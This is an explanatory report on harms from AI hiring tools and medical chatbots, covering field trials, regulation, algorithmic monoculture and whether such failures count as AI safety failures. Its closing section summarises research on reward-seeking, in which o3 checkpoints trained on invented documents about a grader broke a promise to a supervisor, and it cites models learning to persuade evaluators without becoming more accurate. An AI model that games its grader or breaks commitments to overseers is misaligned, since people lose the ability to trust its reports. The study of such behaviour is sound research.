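Some of the best field evidence favours automation. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment company filling customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

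Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to still be in it a month later. The rise in retention matters most, because an interview that merely made applicants look better could produce more offers without producing better matches. Transcripts showed that the AI drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision. Of the applicants who could choose, 78 per cent chose the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

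Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of firms with and without AI. But the AI only asked the questions, so the experiment doesn't test software that ranks or rejects people. The gap between groups could also have widened even though offers rose overall.

In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman built a screening algorithm that adds a bonus to an applicant's score when the model's estimate for them is uncertain. A standard hiring model favours the kinds of people the firm already knows, so the firm never learns whether others would have done well. Suppose a model gives one applicant a 20 per cent chance of being hired after an interview, based on 5,000 similar people, and another a 15 per cent chance, based on only 20. A firm using a standard model interviews the first. If the bonus equals one standard error, the scores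 become 20.6 and 23.0 per cent, and the second applicant gets the interview. If the firm then interviews 400 more people like the second and 15 per cent of them are hired, the bonus shrinks and the second applicant's score falls to 16.7 per cent.

The researchers tested the standard model and the exploring algorithm on a Fortune 500 company's past applications for professional jobs. Both picked applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters picked. The standard model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, while the exploring algorithm selected a more diverse group. A firm can therefore sometimes get better predictions without making its workforce less diverse.

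This was a simulation on historical records, and nobody was hired because of it. The company knew the outcome only for people it had interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened to the rest. Their main measure of quality was whether the company hired someone after an interview, so it could reflect any bias among the interviewers.

### The rules in December 2026

The EU AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. Vendors must manage the risk of bias and design for human oversight, and employers must monitor the system in use. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

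US federal policy has moved away from policing unintended discrimination. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, lowered the priority of disparate-impact enforcement at federal agencies, and the Office of Legal Counsel has since criticized the EEOC's guidelines. By Seyfarth's count, which excludes the iTutorGroup case, the EEOC had not started a lawsuit of its own over an employer's use of AI before the order.

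Several states have regulated AI in hiring. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but postponed the law and then replaced it in May 2026. Since 1 October 2026, employers in Connecticut can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by citing their use of an automated tool, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state's civil rights commission may consider anti-bias testing, and fuller disclosure duties begin in October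 2027.

Unlike New York City's rule, none of these state rules requires employers to publish selection rates, so they may deter discrimination without showing how common it is.

### The data that are missing

To estimate how often hiring tools discriminate, researchers would need a random sample of employers, not just those that choose to publish. They would first need a list of which employers use which tools. As a step towards such a list, New York's state legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on AI's effects on their hiring, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive of audits that identifies each tool's version and keeps old results, because some employers now overwrite last year's audit with this year's.

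For each application, the records would have to include the score, the cut-off, the features the employer had turned on and the outcome, along with the applicant's sex, race, age and any disability. The missing ages in the Workday case show how important these personal details are. Applicants may not want to tell an employer about a disability, so a separate body might have to collect this information and keep it from recruiters.

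The samples would also have to be large. If a tool selects 10 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of another, an analyst needs about 3,200 applicants from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants, that means 160,000 applications in total. Few employers receive that many, but a large vendor's customers together do. Vendors could pool the records if they also kept separate results for each employer and feature.

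Even complete selection rates wouldn't show whether the tool had caused a disparity. A vendor could help find out by introducing a new feature to customers in random order and comparing how the gap between groups changed. Auditors would also need rules about what to inspect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's law leaves them to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

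## Measurements of medical chatbots in use

A company that runs a medical chatbot has the questions and answers but rarely learns whether a person followed the advice or became ill, whereas an employer's records usually show which applicants its software rejected. Researchers have measured how many people ask chatbots medical questions and, in a few clinics, what happened to the patients. They know much less about what happens in between, such as whether people follow the advice.

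### How many people ask

The figure of 40 million people a day comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which used the company's own message data to count ChatGPT users worldwide. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) mistakenly reported it as the number of US adults.

Independent surveys cover users of any chatbot, though the main ones are American. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. KFF, a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late winter (KFF, 2026) and another 2,480 in May (KFF, 2026). The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) gives the result of a Pew Research Center survey.

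| Source | Type | Question to US adults | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Company survey | Used AI for health in the past three months | 3 in 5 |
| Pew, in The Star | Independent, October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | About 2 in 10 |
| Gallup, in Raynes and Maese | Independent, October to December 2025 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
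| KFF | Independent, February to March 2026 | Used AI for health in the past year | 32% |
| KFF | Independent, May 2026 | Use AI for health at least monthly | 29% |

OpenAI's result is about twice the others. According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), the company surveyed ChatGPT users, which would explain the difference. The independent figures are more credible for the population as a whole, and they are rising. In June 2024, only 17 per cent of adults told KFF that they used AI for health at least monthly.

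In KFF's first 2026 poll, 27 per cent of adults had used AI to look up symptoms or conditions in the past year, and 19 per cent to explain a test result or diagnosis. Sixteen per cent had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care, and under-triage could harm this group most directly.

### How many act without a clinician

Of the people who had asked AI about their physical health, 58 per cent told KFF that they followed up with a doctor or other professional. The rest make up about 12 per cent of all US adults. Many of them did not need a doctor, since questions about protein or sore muscles seldom call for an appointment.

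Gallup asked people whether AI advice had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Fourteen per cent of recent users said yes. Raynes and Maese project this to 14 million adults, but that would require 100 million recent users. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a press release from West Health, Gallup's partner in the survey, estimates that just over 66 million people have ever used AI for health. Fourteen per cent of that total is about 9 million people.

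Even 9 million skipped visits in a month would be a lot, but the survey can't separate needless visits, such as for a cold, from urgent ones, such as for a blood clot.

### A model that checks clinicians' work

The largest studies in real care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to clinical officers, who treat patients after three years of training and a supervised year. Penda randomly chose half of the officers to use AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes as they are entered and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

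A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 per cent.

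The tool worked better once clinicians responded to it more. In the first month, they left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. They already made fewer errors in taking histories and ordering tests, but the falls in diagnostic and treatment errors were too small to distinguish from chance. Penda then coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of their visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for colleagues who couldn't see the alerts.

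Patients did not clearly benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda reached only about four in ten patients for this follow-up. It found no case in which AI Consult's advice had actively caused harm. OpenAI paid for the study and several of its employees helped to write it, although the blind ratings limit how far this could have influenced the main result. Because the doctors rated records, a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

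A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested patient outcomes directly. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with no effect. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

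Records again improved and were more likely to contain an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Patient outcomes didn't improve, most likely because nearly everyone recovers from the illnesses these clinics usually treat. In the first study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about one patient in 25 reported not feeling better. Most of those errors evidently did no harm that a patient would notice within eight days. An estimate of injuries based only on a chatbot's error rate would probably be too high for the same reason.

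### Chatbots that talk to patients

In Nairobi, a clinician read every piece of advice before it could affect a patient, but Google's AMIE talks to patients directly. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had AMIE question 100 adults by text before their urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic, then suggest possible diagnoses for them to discuss with the doctor. Another doctor watched each conversation live and could stop it.

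The supervising doctors stopped none of the conversations, but they spoke to three patients: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to clarify when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 55. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the treating doctors had access to its list and about half of the final diagnoses were based on judgement without a confirming test.

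A hundred conversations can't rule out a serious risk. If AMIE endangered 3 per cent of patients, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no case in 100. The clinic also excluded people who needed emergency care, pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. A wrong answer from a public chatbot would be especially dangerous for these groups.

A larger study, also by Google researchers, ran from November 2025 to May 2026. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to a structured assistant or an ordinary chatbot running on the same model. The assistant asked about the coming visit, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. The analysis covered 802 adults and 866 conversations.

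Three clinicians, who didn't know the study's design, rated 272 of the completed conversations. They rated every step as good for safety in 93.7 per cent of conversations with the assistant and 96.4 per cent of those with the ordinary chatbot. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was small, and the assistant's true rate could have been about 8 points lower than the chatbot's. The remaining conversations weren't necessarily dangerous, since a conversation was counted among them if even one step was rated neutral.

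People abandoned 42 per cent of the conversations, and the clinicians saw only the finished ones. If some left because the advice was poor, the ratings are too favourable. The study also compared two chatbots with each other, so it can't show whether either was better than no chatbot.

In Tan and colleagues' study, people who used the assistant felt better prepared (74 per cent, against 57 per cent). The study's most useful result for safety is that their ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. Tan and colleagues' result suggests that their opinion is weak evidence that the information was right.

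### Wrong answers to real questions

The best way to measure wrong answers would be to have doctors grade a random sample of real conversations. The studies in Kenya come closest, although the tool's responses there were meant for clinicians.

Penda's own staff audited an earlier version of AI Consult on 100 randomly selected visits in 2024 and found no unsafe answers. Agweyu and colleagues later had experts review 1,000 outputs that had produced a red alert. The experts judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, a total of 4.2 per cent. Red alerts are the tool's strongest interventions, so the rate across all its outputs could be quite different.

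The same review contrasts with the experiments on automation bias. More than nine in ten of the alerts were at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5 per cent in full and ignored 23.2 per cent. Clinicians at Penda seem to have ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, though patients at home may behave quite differently.

Patients' own reports are a much weaker measure. Eleven per cent of recent users told Gallup that AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. The figure leaves out users who followed bad advice without recognising it, and includes any who mistook sound advice for bad.

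The share of medical chatbots that do badly in a test can differ from the share of users who get a bad answer, because some chatbots are used far more than others. Of the customised medical versions of ChatGPT that Ogundoyin and colleagues catalogued, 86 per cent had fewer than 100 conversations each, while 15 versions had more than 100,000 each.

### From wrong answers to injuries

Suppose 40 million people each ask one health question in a day, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. Then 4,000 people receive a dangerous answer that day. The number injured depends on the share who act on the answer before anyone corrects it, and the share of those who come to harm. Nobody has measured either rate for the general public. All the rates in the table are invented.

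| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously wrong answers | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People who receive one each day | 400 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Share who act on it | 5% | 15% | 40% |
| Share of those who are injured | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Injuries per year | 73 | 10,950 | 1,168,000 |

None of the guesses is absurd, but the highest total is 16,000 times the lowest. A headline figure calculated by multiplying an error rate from a laboratory test by 40 million depends on unstated assumptions about the other two rates.

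The first row is also ambiguous. OpenAI reports billions of health messages a week, which is roughly seven or more a day for each of the 40 million people. If each person receives seven answers a day and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, up to 28,000 people a day would receive a dangerous answer.

A useful error rate would also be specific to a type of question, such as drug doses or urgent symptoms. Nearly two million messages a week concern health insurance, and a wrong answer about a deductible can cost money but is unlikely to injure anyone directly. Including such questions in the total makes chatbots look safer than they are for someone asking about chest pain.

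### What people would do without a chatbot

An injury after bad advice from a chatbot counts against the chatbot only if the person would have fared better without it. Some people would have asked a doctor instead, while others would have searched the web, waited weeks for an appointment or done nothing.

Web search is the most common alternative to chatbots. In KFF's first poll, 68 per cent of adults had used a search engine for health information in the past year, about twice the share who had used AI. In the Oxford trial, people using 2024 chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources. That comparison is becoming harder to repeat because search engines now put AI summaries above their results.

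For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is no medical advice. About one in five users told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason they asked AI. Among recent users, 32 per cent of those in households earning under $24,000 a year told Gallup they had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, compared with 2 per cent of those in households earning $180,000 or more.

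OpenAI makes a similar argument about time, noting that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, they are closed for 73 per cent of the week, so people asking at random times would produce much the same figure.

A simple model shows how much the alternative matters. Take people who are seriously ill. Let s be the share whom the chatbot tells to seek care, and w the share who would have stayed at home without it. If everyone follows the advice, the chatbot gets a share ws into care who would have missed it, and keeps a share (1 − w)(1 − s) at home who would have gone. It does more good than harm when

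w > 1 − s.

Suppose 1,000 people are seriously ill, 300 of them would stay at home without a chatbot, and the chatbot recognises 80 per cent of serious cases. It sends 240 of the 300 to a doctor and keeps 140 of the other 700 away, so 100 more people get care. If only 100 would have stayed at home, it sends 80 to a doctor and keeps 180 away, so 100 fewer people get care. The same chatbot can therefore help a group with little access to doctors but harm one with good access.

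In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health recognised 48 per cent of emergencies, so it would be beneficial only if more than 52 per cent of people would otherwise have stayed at home. For a model that recognises 94 per cent, the lowest rate among the stronger models in that test, the threshold is only 6 per cent. These rates are based on four vignettes, so they can't establish whether the models are beneficial, but they show how much a better model could lower the threshold.

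### The case that chatbots prevent more harm

Some evidence supports the argument that chatbots do more good than harm. In a Gallup survey, 22 per cent of recent users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, more than the 14 per cent who said they had skipped a visit. Both figures rely on users' judgments of their own cases, and some of the skipped visits were probably unnecessary.

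There are also reports of AI tools helping individual patients. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost some of her vision. The family blamed tiredness, but ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. A blood pressure reading supported the warning, and the mother went to hospital. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

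OpenAI chose stories to make its product look good and lawyers choose injuries to make it look bad, so neither collection can show which outcome is more common. On present evidence, chatbots plausibly help more people than they injure, particularly where doctors are scarce, but nobody has demonstrated this.

An insurer or a national health service could test the claim in a randomised trial by offering a good health chatbot to a random half of its members and comparing emergency admissions, late diagnoses and deaths in the two halves. The trial would have to count everyone, including people who never opened the chatbot, because those who choose to use one may differ in health from those who don't.

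Such a trial might need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, according to simulations cited by Agweyu and colleagues. For example, it would need about 110,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in deaths and hospital admissions from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent. It would need to be larger still because many people in the comparison group would already be using their own chatbot. If the offer changed the behaviour of only a third of members, the average effect would be a third as large and the trial would need about nine times as many people.

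Companies could make this research cheaper by releasing new health features to regions in random order. Researchers could then compare medical records from regions that have the feature with records from regions that don't have it yet.

### Rules for consumer health chatbots

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Makers of general chatbots disclaim this purpose in their terms, which helps keep the chatbots outside the device rules even though many people use them to diagnose themselves. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that supports health professionals, but not software that advises patients.

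In January 2026 OpenAI urged the FDA to create a clearer route to approval for consumer products. It said the agency's disease-by-disease approach could require data on every possible disease, which would be "neither feasible nor necessary". That is a fair objection to testing every disease, but a regulator could still require tests on a fixed list of emergencies and dangerous drugs.

State law applies separately. The Nelson family's lawsuit, for example, relies partly on California's law about AI and medical licences.

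Classifying consumer chatbots as medical devices would also reveal more cases of harm, because device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. This duty would not cover cases the company never learns about.

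## What the failures share and whether they are AI safety failures

Different laws cover hiring software and medical chatbots, but the two fail in similar ways. Developers optimise something measurable instead of the real aim, and a wrong output looks like a right one. One system repeats the error across many decisions, and several parties share the responsibility for it.

### The common pattern

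| Feature | Biased hiring tool | False medical advice | Where it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable stand-in replaces the real aim | Managers' past choices stand in for ability | Test scores and users' approval stand in for sound advice | iTutorGroup's alleged age limits, which someone must have chosen |
| Errors look like normal output | An unfairly low score is one number among thousands | An invented dose reads like a real one | Absurd answers that anyone would notice |
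| One system repeats the error | A vendor's model scores applicants to many employers | A chatbot answers millions of people | Random errors, which differ from one answer to the next |
| Several parties share responsibility | Vendor, employer and recruiter | Developer, company running the service and patient | A firm that builds and runs its own tool, as Amazon did |

Developers may use a stand-in because they can't get the data they want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Raji and Dobbe, describes a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson system. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system drew on official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended before any doctor felt confident enough to use it on a real patient.

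Stand-ins don't explain every failure. A chatbot may lack a rare fact, and a general-purpose language model's bias in screening résumés comes from its training, not from an employer's choice of what to predict.

The split in responsibility also has different effects in the two fields. When a medical chatbot gives bad advice, the person hurt is usually the user, who can take the answer to a doctor. Recruiters use hiring tools, but the bias hurts applicants, who didn't choose the tool and may not know it exists. A warning not to rely on the output might protect a patient who reads it, but it can protect an applicant only if the recruiter heeds it.

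### Where the likeness breaks

A single biased rejection is much harder to identify than a single wrong dose, which a pharmacist can catch by checking a reference book. In the earlier example, a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women. If the women are as able as the men, about 12 of the 82 rejected women lost a place because of the bias, but their rejections look the same as the other 70.

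An investigator with access to a hiring model can check a single decision for bias by testing the same résumé under two names. Some medical answers are hard to judge even individually, such as the asthma advice on which the doctors in the triage studies disagreed. But single errors are usually easier to identify in medical advice than in hiring, and this affects how to monitor these systems. A public register of incidents could collect false medical statements one at a time, but it would miss most biased rejections, because neither the applicant nor the recruiter knows that one has occurred.

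Progress also affects the two problems differently. A chatbot that learns more medicine should make fewer factual errors, but a hiring model that gets better at predicting biased managers' decisions will copy their bias more exactly.

### When everyone uses the same model

Suppose ten employers each reject half their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use one model with the same settings, they all reject the same half. If five use the shared model and five decide independently, about 1 applicant in 64 gets ten rejections.

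Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes, because recruiters often agree about a weak résumé without any software, and firms that buy the same model may give it different criteria.

A bias audit of one employer can't detect this problem. Suppose a model rejects 50 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another, so that the impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8. If ten employers rejected applicants at these rates independently, about 0.6 per cent of the disadvantaged group would be rejected by all ten. If they shared one model, 60 per cent would be. The impact ratio at each employer would be 0.8 in both cases.

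Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They note the danger that every employer will reject the same applicants, which *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls outcome homogenization. But their main result is that employers can end up with worse staff when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters.

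In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or the common algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which both firms do best to choose the algorithm, whatever the other does, but would hire better people on average if both used recruiters. The conditions are:

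- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either ranking is better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

For example, suppose one applicant is outstanding and the rest are equally ordinary. A recruiter ranks the outstanding applicant first 60 per cent of the time, and the software does so 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each ranks this applicant near the bottom. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

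| | The other firm uses a recruiter | The other firm uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the software | 56% | 40% |

The software is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it and each has a 40 per cent chance. If both had kept their recruiters, each would have had a 42 per cent chance. Two recruiters judge the applicant separately and both miss only 16 per cent of the time, whereas the shared software misses 20 per cent. Software that was right more than 84 per cent of the time would be better than two recruiters, so the theorem shows that monoculture can lower the quality of hiring, not that it usually does.

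*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice or their own interests. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. But the bound doesn't show who bears the loss, and total welfare could fall very little even if every employer rejected the same people.

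Medical advice has a similar problem. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask a second app, but if both run on the same model, the second opinion is worth much less than another doctor's. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) warns that if organisations in sectors such as healthcare all rely on a few AI systems, a single flaw could cause failures in many of them at once. One advantage of a shared model is that its developer can correct an error for everyone at the same time.

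### The argument for calling them safety failures

The case for the name is short:

1. AI safety is about preventing unintended harm from AI systems.
2. Biased hiring tools and false medical advice cause unintended harm.
3. They are therefore AI safety failures.

The definition in the first line has some official support. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and proposed treating it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". This definition is even broader because it includes deliberate harm. Under it, iTutorGroup's alleged age limits would also be an AI safety failure, if software that follows a simple rule counts as AI.

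Engineers in older fields have usually used "safety" in a narrower sense. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, write that traditional safety management focuses on preventing accidental harm, and ask whether safety engineers can realistically take on the moral, social and economic harms that AI causes. Bromide poisoning is a physical injury, which any safety engineer would recognise. An applicant who never gets an interview loses income and fair treatment, so biased hiring is a safety failure only if "safety" covers such losses.

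The claim that these systems cause unintended harm also needs checking case by case. No one has identified a victim of Amazon's program, ChatGPT's answer in the bromide case is unknown, and the programmer at St George's may have known about the bias.

Raji and Dobbe object to making the designer's intentions central. They point out that a system can benefit the company that builds it while harming other people, sometimes with the company's knowledge, so "unintended" is too lenient a word for such harm.

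### Whether to keep the word for catastrophes

Some people would reserve the term "AI safety" for loss of control over advanced systems and other catastrophes. Employment law and medical regulation already deal with discrimination and bad advice, while few institutions are preparing for an AI system that nobody can stop. If the term covers every harmful mistake, money and attention meant for the rarer dangers could go to more familiar ones.

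In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue against defining AI safety around existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They think such a definition may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the catastrophic predictions. To find out what the field studies, they searched for research published up to November 2023 and narrowed 2,783 papers to 383. Of the eight groups of papers, the largest dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest included those on existential risk.

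This is good evidence that the published field was broader than its reputation, but weaker evidence that hiring bias belongs in it, partly because a count of papers can't settle what "safety" should mean. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and did not search separately for bias or fairness. They excluded papers tied to one application, which would have removed most studies of recruitment or medical advice. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place.

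The graver danger already has a narrower term, "loss of control". People who want to prioritize it can argue for that directly without denying that a chatbot's dangerous advice is a safety problem.

### Faults of competence and faults of aim

Another objection is that these failures are defects of quality. On this view, a chatbot that invents a dose lacks knowledge, and a hiring model trained on poor data needs better data, while AI safety is specifically concerned with systems that are good at pursuing the wrong goal.

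Only some of the failures fit that description of incompetence. When GPT-4 accepted the false premise about Tylenol, it had the knowledge to reject it. A hiring model that accurately predicts biased managers' choices is competent at the wrong task. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem more generally as goal misspecification, which means giving a model an imperfect proxy for the intended goal. It cites an experiment in which feedback on a model's answers made the model better at convincing human evaluators that it was right without making it more accurate.

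Incompetence can also be a safety problem. Raji and Dobbe discuss the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian when she crossed outside a crosswalk. This was a failure of both competence and safety. US accident investigators also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture", because managers could check on test drivers' behaviour but rarely did.

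Raji and Dobbe conclude that accident reports seldom attribute accidents to a technical malfunction alone and usually identify problems in how people and organisations used the system. They chose a few cases to illustrate this, so they can't establish how often it holds. But it fits the hiring and medical failures, where recruiters follow biased recommendations, patients leave out symptoms, and companies withhold their test results. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, criticises the first International AI Safety Report on similar grounds.

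Not every defect is a safety failure. A chatbot's mistake may be harmless, so severity matters as well as the kind of error.

### Whether progress will solve them

The remaining objection is that better models may fix these failures and leave the harder problem of loss of control unsolved. Bengio and colleagues report that hallucinations have generally become less likely, but that no combination of methods yet makes AI systems as reliable as critical uses require. They also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions.

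A lower error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries. If dangerous answers fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000 while use grows fivefold, the same number of people receive one.

Even if progress eventually solves the problem, the failures are safety failures until then. The objection works better as advice about priorities. A researcher who expects the next generation of models to stop giving invented doses has a good reason to work on something else, but has no similar reason to expect those models to fix biased hiring records.

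On balance, "AI safety failure" is a fair name for dangerous medical advice that nobody intended. It is also defensible for unintended hiring bias, if economic and social harm count as safety problems. It is wrong for cases where someone deliberately uses software to exclude applicants.

### Where institutions have drawn the line

The International AI Safety Report is a review of the evidence by about 100 experts, with an advisory panel that governments nominate. Its first two editions treat the failures differently.

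| Edition | Bias | False medical advice | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A risk from malfunctions | A risk from malfunctions, under reliability | A risk from malfunctions |
| February 2026 | Outside the edition's scope | A risk from malfunctions, under reliability | A risk from malfunctions |

In the 2025 edition, Bengio defines malfunctions as a source of unintended harm, which is close to the definition in the argument above. The bias chapter covers résumé screening and includes research in which models often favoured White women's names over Black women's. The reliability chapter uses false medical advice as an example.

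The 2026 edition narrows its subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and, according to a footnote, no longer addresses bias, environmental effects, privacy or copyright. Bengio and colleagues present this as a division of labour with other efforts, including a United Nations scientific panel, so the change doesn't imply that bias has become harmless or was never a safety issue. The boundary is also hard to maintain, since their own table of reliability problems lists "inaccurate and biased medical information" as a hallucination.

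On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a government statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. False medical advice isn't among his examples, all of which involve deliberate misuse.

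Kyle presented this as continuity. His written statement, published by UK Parliament, says that the name better reflects priorities the staff had "always focussed on" and that their work doesn't centre on deciding what counts as bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, saw a loss. He told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government had previously committed to tackling these risks through its own institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still planned to tackle them.

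The institute did not limit itself to misuse. In a statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks might also come "from the models themselves". An unintended failure could therefore fall within the institute's remit if it was serious enough, but discrimination was explicitly not a focus. These decisions show how governments divide up work, but they are poor evidence of what "safety" means, because an institute can leave out a real safety problem that another body handles.

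### What the cases teach about more capable systems

A stand-in can mislead a far more capable system too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) begins with a pneumonia-detection model that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of signs of the disease. It then considers a model that learns to pursue the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. This behaviour, which the paper calls reward-seeking, is hard to detect because a model that pursues a high score and one that tries to do the task properly behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

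To separate the two, the researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about the grader. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another version on documents with these preferences reversed. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

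The late copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early copy the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The belief that honesty would score well changed the late copy's behaviour. The documents did not teach it to lie, because it had broken the promise about as often before it read any of them.

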